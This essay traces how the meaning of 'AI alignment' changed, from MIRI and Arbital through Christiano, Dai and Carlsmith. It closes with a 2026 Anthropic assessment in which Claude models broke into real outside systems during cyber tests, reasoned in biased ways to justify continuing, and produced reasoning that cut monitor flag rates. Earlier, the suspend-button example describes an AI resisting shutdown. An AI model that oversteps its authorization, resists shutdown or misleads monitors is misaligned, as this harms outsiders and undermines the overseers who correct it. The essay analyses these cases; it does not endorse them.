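That agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Soares and Fallenstein, contains MIRI's first formal definition of "aligned". It calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition is in terms of goals, and it covers two of the agenda's three challenges: making an agent pursue the goals it has, and specifying beneficial ones. It leaves out the third, which is to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. A few paragraphs later, on the same page, Soares and Fallenstein use "aligned" in a narrower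 sense. They write that reliable, error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are also aligned with human interests, which treats reliability as a separate requirement, so "aligned" refers only to having beneficial goals.

According to the same recollection, MIRI shortened Russell's phrase because it did not want people to mistake the problem of teaching an AI what to value for the whole of alignment. The writer also objected that "value alignment" can suggest that humans and AIs each have values and that the task is to bring the two sets together. Yudkowsky had used "values" for humanity's true preferences, so in his usage an AI's own aims would not be values.

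These reasons explain the preference for "AI alignment" over "value alignment", but neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI seems to have published a reason for giving up "Friendly". A commenter on *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives a second-hand explanation, recalling that Yudkowsky's meaning was far enough from the plain one to confuse people. That is plausible, given how much the 2001 glossary had to rule out. The Arbital entry's remark about self-sovereignty suggests that the field also needed a name that covered Genies, which it had begun to study.

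In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford titled "The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". His main example was the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, recast as a robot that gets a utility of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The people in the workshop also care about floods and deaths, which this function omits. The robot also never has a reason to stop. If another bucket raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%, expected utility rises by 0.0009, and the water on the floor does not lower it. Yudkowsky told the audience that people are doing AI alignment theory when they ask how to repair such a mismatch so that "it doesn't just break again later".

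In the talk, "alignment" already included more than giving an AI the right utility function. One subproblem, how to give the robot a suspend button, is about correcting an AI whose utility function may be wrong. If the robot expects more utility while it is running, it will stop people from pressing the button, and if it expects more from being suspended, it will press the button itself or trick people into pressing it. Setting the two expectations equal did not work either, because the robot then behaved as though the button did not exist. Yudkowsky called this an open problem.

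### The wide definition

Arbital's main page on the subject, which Yudkowsky created in March 2015, went through the same change of name. Early revisions opened with "value alignment theory" and gave "AI alignment theory" as the alternative. Later ones opened with "the alignment problem for advanced agents", or "AI alignment", and kept "value alignment problem" for the main subproblem. The older name remained in the titles of several other pages, including the glossary.

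The final text uses the wide definition of AI alignment, based on whether running advanced AIs has good outcomes. Yudkowsky treated both "advanced agent" and "good" as metasyntactic placeholders, so the definition is as open as that of "value". It also covers questions that are not about design, and he gives the example of the debate over how quickly an AI might gain ability once it passes certain thresholds.

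*Value achievement dilemma* shows how the problems fit together, from the broadest to the most specific.

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Value achievement dilemma | How can intelligent life from Earth achieve an acceptable share of its potential value? |
| AI alignment problem | How can people create AIs such that running them has outcomes of acceptably high value? |
| Value alignment problem | How can people create AIs that want to bring about events of high value? |
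| Value identification problem | How can people pinpoint high-value outcomes in the AI's decision-making? |

The middle two rows show the distinction that MIRI wanted to preserve. An AI without the right goals might still have good effects, because it accepts correction or because its makers have confined it. Arbital therefore counts both corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and "boxing" (restricting what an AI can reach) as parts of the alignment problem. It does not count making humans more intelligent, which is another route to a good future.

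### The rocket and the bridge

Yudkowsky explained the term "alignment" by comparing an AI to a rocket, which has to be pointed in a particular direction once it is built. He used the same comparison to argue against the term "control problem", which sounds as if the rocket already points somewhere bad and its makers must wrestle it round. His objection is more to the term's tone than to its content, since the wide definition of "alignment" includes boxing, which is a way of controlling an AI whose behaviour has gone wrong.

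He objected to the term "AI safety" because it understates how far alignment should be part of building an AI. He wrote that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. An engineer who calculates the load on a beam is designing the bridge. In the same way, getting good outcomes should be part of what it means to build an advanced AI, rather than a second job that begins once the machine works.

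This is only partly true of bridges. Calculating loads is part of bridge design, but weight limits, inspections and safety codes exist apart from the design of any single bridge, and engineers call this work safety without implying that it is optional. "Safe" can also describe something designed into a machine rather than added once it is finished. Shapiro and Schachter presented their paper at a 2002 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) called *Safe Learning Agents*. Another paper there was about Lyapunov design for reinforcement learning, a method from control theory that builds a guarantee of stability into the controller.

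A larger difficulty is that a bridge has to stay up to carry traffic, so anyone who wants a working bridge has a reason to want a safe one. Russell's November 2014 essay makes a comparison with the same limitation. It says that containment is an intrinsic part of fusion research, but a plasma that escapes its container stops producing energy. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, plans, invents and achieves its goal without producing good outcomes for people. If Yudkowsky was right that such an AI is possible, then people can build a powerful AI without knowing how to get good outcomes from it, and that possibility is the reason for having a field of alignment. The bridge comparison supports a recommendation about how developers should organize their work, but it doesn't show that building a powerful AI and getting good outcomes from it are the same problem.

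### Pointing and good outcomes

The rocket comparison also conflicts with the wide definition. The definition requires good outcomes, but a rocket can be aimed accurately at a city. If builders want everyone to obey their founder and their AI brings this about, they have aligned it according to the comparison, but not according to the definition unless that obedience is good. An AI that aims at the right things can also cause a bad outcome, for example by misjudging a chemical reaction and poisoning a lake.

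Yudkowsky could answer that he meant the rocket comparison to explain his choice of word, not to define it. But readers remember an image more easily than a stated definition. Paul Christiano's narrow definition, that an aligned AI tries to do what its operator wants, fits the rocket comparison better than Arbital's does.

### Total alignment and limited tasks

Arbital also described degrees of alignment. *Total alignment* defines an advanced agent as totally aligned when it can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, and therefore of the plans that lead to it. Its assessments reflect every distinction that people make, or should make, between good and bad outcomes.

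A totally aligned AI would not need simplified orders like "try to have a low impact". People give those orders because they can't list everything they would object to, but an AI that searches hard enough may find an objectionable plan that the order narrowly fails to rule out. A totally aligned AI could think of a very strange plan and still recognize what was wrong with it.

An AI for a limited task needs to capture much less of human value. In the abstract of his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". The AI would have to know what a strawberry is, when to stop and which side effects to avoid, but not whether a world with more freedom and less comfort would be better. Arbital calls an AI of this kind "narrowly value-aligned", where "narrowly" describes how much of human value the AI has captured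 and is unrelated to Christiano's definition. Such an AI could not secure a good future on its own, but it might give people more time by preventing later projects from destroying the world.

Total alignment describes how an AI evaluates outcomes, so it does not guarantee good ones. Arbital adds that the agent's estimates will be well calibrated only if it does not systematically misjudge probabilities and its search through possible plans does not select for its own errors, as in Goodhart's Curse. A totally aligned AI with badly mistaken beliefs could therefore cause a disaster. A narrowly aligned AI that moves the strawberry and stops would satisfy the wide definition if people had asked for something worth having.

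### The name spreads

In davidad's account, "AI alignment" became popular in 2018. Rohin Shah used it for a research newsletter that April, and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, took it as its name in July. Wikipedia's editors renamed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. Russell himself moved away from the word, trying "provably beneficial AI" and then settling on "the control problem", which Arbital had rejected as adversarial.

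By 2025 the term had reached the main academic conferences. The call for a special track on AI alignment at AAAI's 2026 conference, reproduced on Language Log, covers work on making systems' goals and actions agree with human values. Its topics include governance, deliberate misuse and the participation of affected communities, so its scope is closer to Arbital's wide definition than to the rocket analogy.

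"Value alignment" remains in use alongside "AI alignment". In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) defines value alignment as the problem of designing AI agents that do "what we really want them to do". Hu gives four readings of that phrase: what we intend, what we prefer, what is in our best interest, and what is morally right. Students therefore learn that the term is ambiguous when they learn its definition, whereas the ambiguity of "Friendly AI" was left to a glossary on page 247.

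## The dispute over what "aligned" means

On 7 April 2018 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, published a definition of "aligned" that differed from Arbital's. He called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Solving the alignment problem would then mean learning how to build powerful AI that meets this condition. He noted that his definition was significantly narrower than some others.

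The narrow definition is about an AI's motives. Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what their employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that their employer would object to it. They might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Knowing more would make them better at the job without making them more aligned.

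### Apples and oranges

Suppose A goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is "trying to do what H wants" on the *de dicto* reading, which means that A's aim is to do whatever H wants, but not on the *de re* reading, which means that A is trying to do the particular thing H in fact wants, which is to buy oranges. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so A is aligned despite its mistake about what H prefers.

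An aligned AI would also try to follow H's wishes about when to ask questions. It would weigh how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It could misjudge whether to ask, too, and still be aligned.

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for an AI to try to do something, and an AI's training objective doesn't settle what it is trying to do. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people are not motivated to have as many descendants as possible.

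He thought "what H wants" was even harder to pin down. In later comments he explained that he meant an idealized want, rather than whatever H wants at the moment. If a helper overlooks something that would have completely changed H's mind, people ordinarily say the helper made a mistake. This brings the narrow definition closer to extrapolated volition than it first appears. The AI has to aim at what H would want with better information, but it can be wrong about what that is.

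### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah defended the narrow definition in the comments when LessWrong reran Christiano's post later in 2018. Researchers had usually divided the problem into defining the behaviour they wanted, for example with a utility function, and then building something to optimize it. Shah read Christiano as dividing the problem into motivation (getting an AI to try to do what people want) and competence (making it capable enough to succeed).

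Shah preferred this division partly because he expected a well-motivated but incompetent AI to cause mostly small problems, whereas a slightly wrong definition can lead to disaster under powerful optimization, as in Goodhart's Curse. He could also imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to work out the best possible behaviour for his goals. The division also allows an AI and its operator to keep talking as the work proceeds.

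Shah acknowledged that few people had worked on the division and that it was informal, whereas the older approach could use the mathematics of expected utility. He also acknowledged that many researchers would argue that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like a utility maximizer, which would bring back the old problems, but he did not find that argument compelling.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, later questioned whether motivation and competence are separate. In his example, engineers build a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person and connect it to a superintelligent machine that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the machine to pursue something terrible. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted the result. Dai replied that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted.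 Shah then said the distinction was a poor fit for systems containing several agents. Christiano thought it did apply, and that this system was unaligned in any situation where the imitation would ask such a question.

Two supporters of the narrow definition disagreed about how to apply it to the same machine. The older division between definition and optimization did not help much either, since Shah couldn't say which kind of failure it was.

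### Dai's case for the wide definition

Dai thought separating motivation from competence could be useful, but he objected to treating motivation as the urgent part and reserving the word "alignment" for it. Doing so left out two problems he considered urgent: helping people understand their own values, and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs.

An AI aligned in Christiano's sense could still damage its users' values. Dai suggested that it might give people power faster than their moral thinking could develop, or offer them something far more addictive than today's video games. It might produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments while sincerely trying to help. An AI aligned with Alice would also not stop her from using it to manipulate Bob.

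He also worried about practical confusion. If Christiano called alignment the most urgent problem, readers who knew Arbital's definition would think Christiano meant a much larger set of problems. If someone expressed optimism about Christiano's work, the same readers might conclude that the larger set was easier to solve than anyone had claimed.

Dai argued that the wide meaning came first, quoting Arbital's main page on alignment and its definition of total alignment, which refers to whatever people "really do or really should value". Both passages include the question of what people should want. "Friendliness" had also included that question, and MIRI seemed to have adopted "alignment" as its exact synonym.

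### Christiano's replies

Christiano had previously written about "AI control". He said he changed the name in 2017, after an email thread with several people from MIRI. One of them, Rob Bensinger, objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment" for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, which arises between developers and the AI they build. Christiano thought an AI that tries to do what its principal wants would solve that problem, but he admitted he had probably misunderstood Bensinger. The compromise wording in the thread was somewhat broader than Christiano's definition because it included limiting the harm from an AI with the wrong aims, for example by boxing it.

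He also argued that people already used the word narrowly. He considered MIRI's 2014 phrase about a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals" basically the same as his own definition, and MIRI's writers usually explained alignment as pointing an AI in the right direction. He thought nearly every topic Arbital listed under AI alignment fit the narrow definition. The borderline case was "mindcrime", the harm an AI might do to conscious minds that it simulates.

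Dai answered that Arbital explicitly included estimates of how quickly an AI might gain ability, which have nothing to do with pointing it at a goal. He also thought MIRI's phrase differed from Christiano's definition. If H is wrong about her own values and wants something harmful, an AI that tries to do it is aligned with her by Christiano's definition but is not pursuing a beneficial goal. This objection led Christiano to explain that he meant "want" in an idealized sense. That removes much of the difference, but Dai pointed out that "want" doesn't normally have that meaning, so readers would keep misunderstanding it.

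Christiano's most substantial objection was that the wide definition might not separate alignment from capability. An AI that predicts the world better will usually produce better outcomes, so research on prediction would seem to count as alignment research. Dai accepted this for predictions where a mistake could threaten humanity's survival. He proposed including problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI design might be the best way to solve. This excludes few problems, since a sufficiently capable AI would arguably be the best way to solve almost anything.

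In a later discussion, Christiano extended the objection to AI ethics and to work on sharing the benefits of AI fairly, both of which could improve outcomes. He argued that under Arbital's definition, almost everyone in AI could say they worked on alignment, and the definition's supporters would have no grounds to complain when people stretched the word. He suggested calling the broad problem "beneficial AI", because in ordinary English the phrase already means AI with good consequences.

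Neither side has a clear claim to the word based on dates. Arbital's page dates from March 2015, three years before Christiano's post. Christiano first thought the page was more recent, then corrected himself and accepted it as evidence of early broad usage. But MIRI had published its definition in terms of goals about three months before the page.

### What each side conceded

Christiano agreed that people should not use a definition to implicitly set research priorities. He said he shouldn't have written that broader definitions include problems he considered "much less urgent". He later decided that the wording, which is still in the post, basically expressed his view. He estimated that work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai replied that about 20 people worked full-time on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody worked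 on the corruption of values. By Christiano's estimate, about two people should have been working on it, and Christiano thought that was roughly right.

Dai conceded that Bensinger's private remarks made MIRI's usage less clear than its public pages suggested. He was willing to call the wide problem "beneficial AI" and the narrow one "AI alignment" if everyone agreed to switch. Shah said he had been discussing how to get AIs to do what people want, while Dai was discussing how to make the future go well. He had not meant his claim about urgency to cover the problems Dai raised.

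### Attempts to divide the word

In *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* (2023), the LessWrong user Roko proposed replacing "alignment" with two new words. "Aimability" means creating AI systems that do what their creator or user intends, whether or not it is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing the goals that lead to the best outcomes. Respondents to Roko's Twitter polls had split fairly evenly between these two meanings of "alignment". Roko argued that without a separate word for the choice of goals, researchers would concentrate on aimability, where progress is easier to measure, and extremists might end up choosing the goals.

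Aimability differs slightly from Christiano's alignment. The AI that buys apples is trying to do what its operator wants but fails to do what she intended, so it is aligned in Christiano's narrow sense but not fully aimable.

Some commenters replied that the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" already marked Roko's distinction. Another commenter thought aimability and goalcraft were two stages of one project, since people could use an aimable AI to end the period of greatest danger, or to help them work out what goals to choose. One commenter said Yudkowsky used "alignment" only for aimability, which he considered the harder part. If so, his later usage was narrower than the definition he had written for Arbital.

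In 2022, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit instead distinguished direct from social alignment by whose goals count. Direct alignment concerns the goals of whoever operates the AI, while social alignment concerns its effects on wider society. Alice's manipulative AI is directly aligned with her but may be badly aligned with a society that includes Bob.

Other writers concluded that the word had too many meanings to divide into two. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* lists six problems that people have called "the Alignment Problem", including preventing AI agents from taking over, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, preserving human agency and securing good long-term outcomes. Another is getting an AI to solve problems as its users or designers specify them, and the smiley-face AI fully meets that standard.

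### An empty word in practice

In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues compare "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word with no fixed referent that different groups fill with their own meanings. They found that researchers use "alignment" to mean agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, intentions, goals or values, and sometimes the prevention of far-future catastrophes.

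People who train a language model need a working meaning for "aligned", because they need data that show which answers are better. According to Kirk and colleagues, they have to decide whether to ask for good answers in general or for named qualities such as honesty, and whether to define those qualities or let raters interpret them. Google wrote detailed guidelines for its LaMDA model, with a definition of safety based on the company's own principles. A Stanford dataset used votes on Reddit as a sign of helpfulness. In another study, researchers asked people how much an edit had improved an answer's "alignment with human values" but did not define the phrase.

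Arbital also left the word "value" open, but explicitly defined it as whatever the speaker thinks is right. When a model is trained on human ratings, the meaning of "aligned" depends on whoever writes the instructions or rates the answers, and users of the finished model may never learn whose view it reflects.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), by a former research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, traces some of the confusion to OpenAI's GPT-3. That model could translate a word if a user gave it a list of translated words to continue, but it did not reliably follow instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to turn such models into convenient products, and many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what people want. The essay objects that this usage mixes what an AI wants with what it can do.

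The essay separates "intent alignment", in which an AI behaves as intended, from "value alignment", in which it acts according to someone's values. But "intent alignment" is also the usual name for Christiano's narrow definition, which doesn't require an AI to behave as intended. The AI that buys apples is intent-aligned by Christiano's definition but not by the essay's.

The essay also distinguishes alignment from assurance, the ability to tell whether an AI is aligned. When a company calls its model aligned, it may mean only that its staff see the model as aligned. The essay argues that such confusions all make the situation look better than it is. An AI might also be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit.

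According to Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, people solve the problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, can safely use those agents' main beneficial abilities, and avoid a "loss of control". In a loss of control, AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they dominate the planet. This definition doesn't require AIs to have particular motives, so confining an AI can contribute to a solution, as it can under Arbital's definition.

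Carlsmith's definition of a solution does not require a good future. A totalitarian regime could solve the problem in this sense and then use its AIs for terrible ends. An AI built to destroy the world has not "gone rogue" if it tries to do so, because its maker intended it. A solution also does not require what the essay calls "complete alignment", in which AIs fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith wants people to have safe help from AIs with these larger questions, and doubts that people need to settle them in advance.

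Three invented cases show how the definitions differ. The table gives the verdict on whether each case counts as success.

| Definition | A well-meaning AI makes a harmful mistake | A hostile AI does useful work in secure confinement | An AI faithfully serves a tyrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (Christiano) | Yes | No | Yes, if the tyrant would still want it on reflection |
| Wide (Arbital) | No | Yes, if the outcome is good | No |
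| Aimability (Roko) | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Yes, if people keep control and can still get the main benefits | Yes, if people can get the main benefits | Yes |

### A case from September 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the word "aligned" to real events in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

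Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because it showed biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercises.

Under the wide definition, the incidents were alignment failures because running the AIs harmed outsiders, regardless of what the models believed. The configuration error was also part of the failure, since Arbital included confinement in the alignment problem. If the tests had been properly isolated, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody, and there would have been little reason to call those runs alignment failures under the wide definition.

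Under the narrow definition, whether the models were aligned depends on what they were trying to do. Nobody running the tests wanted an attack on a real company, but a model that sincerely mistook a real company for a practice target would resemble the AI that bought apples. Anthropic took a similar view in July, describing the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after further study, which included rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. The table covers the three incidents it examined in depth.

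| Model | What the investigation found | Verdict under the narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorized this. | Partly an honest mistake, though it almost never questioned the assumption |
| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but continued in most reruns. | Mixed |
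| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference to its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. | Probably misaligned |

The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest because inability does not explain its mistake. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. In Shah's terms, the model seems to have been competent enough to see what was happening, but its drive to finish the task seems to have affected its conclusion. The apples example, by contrast, assumes that the AI's false belief is honest.

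Recklessness is harder to classify, because it could be called either a faulty motive or poor judgement. A driver who speeds to get a passenger to the airport is trying to do what the passenger wants, but gives too little weight to the passenger's wish that nobody get hurt. Christiano's account of when to ask questions favours calling this a faulty motive when the stakes are high and the AI knows it, as Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real.

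The difficulty that Christiano had acknowledged with "trying" also arose in the investigation. Anthropic reported that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A model's own account of its reasons can also be misleading. One monitoring system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the setting as simulated, and about 50% without the reasoning.

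The researchers then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model said it believed the setting or the people in it were fake, this time correctly. No outsider was harmed, and a model that correctly recognizes an exercise may be doing what its operator wants. Anthropic was still concerned because a model may be unable to reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

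Anthropic's use of "misaligned" therefore matches neither Arbital's nor Christiano's. Anthropic treats the configuration error as a failure in a separate layer of safety, whereas Arbital's wide definition covers both layers. Anthropic also counts careless action and biased reasoning as misalignment without first establishing what the model was trying to do, which Christiano's definition would require.
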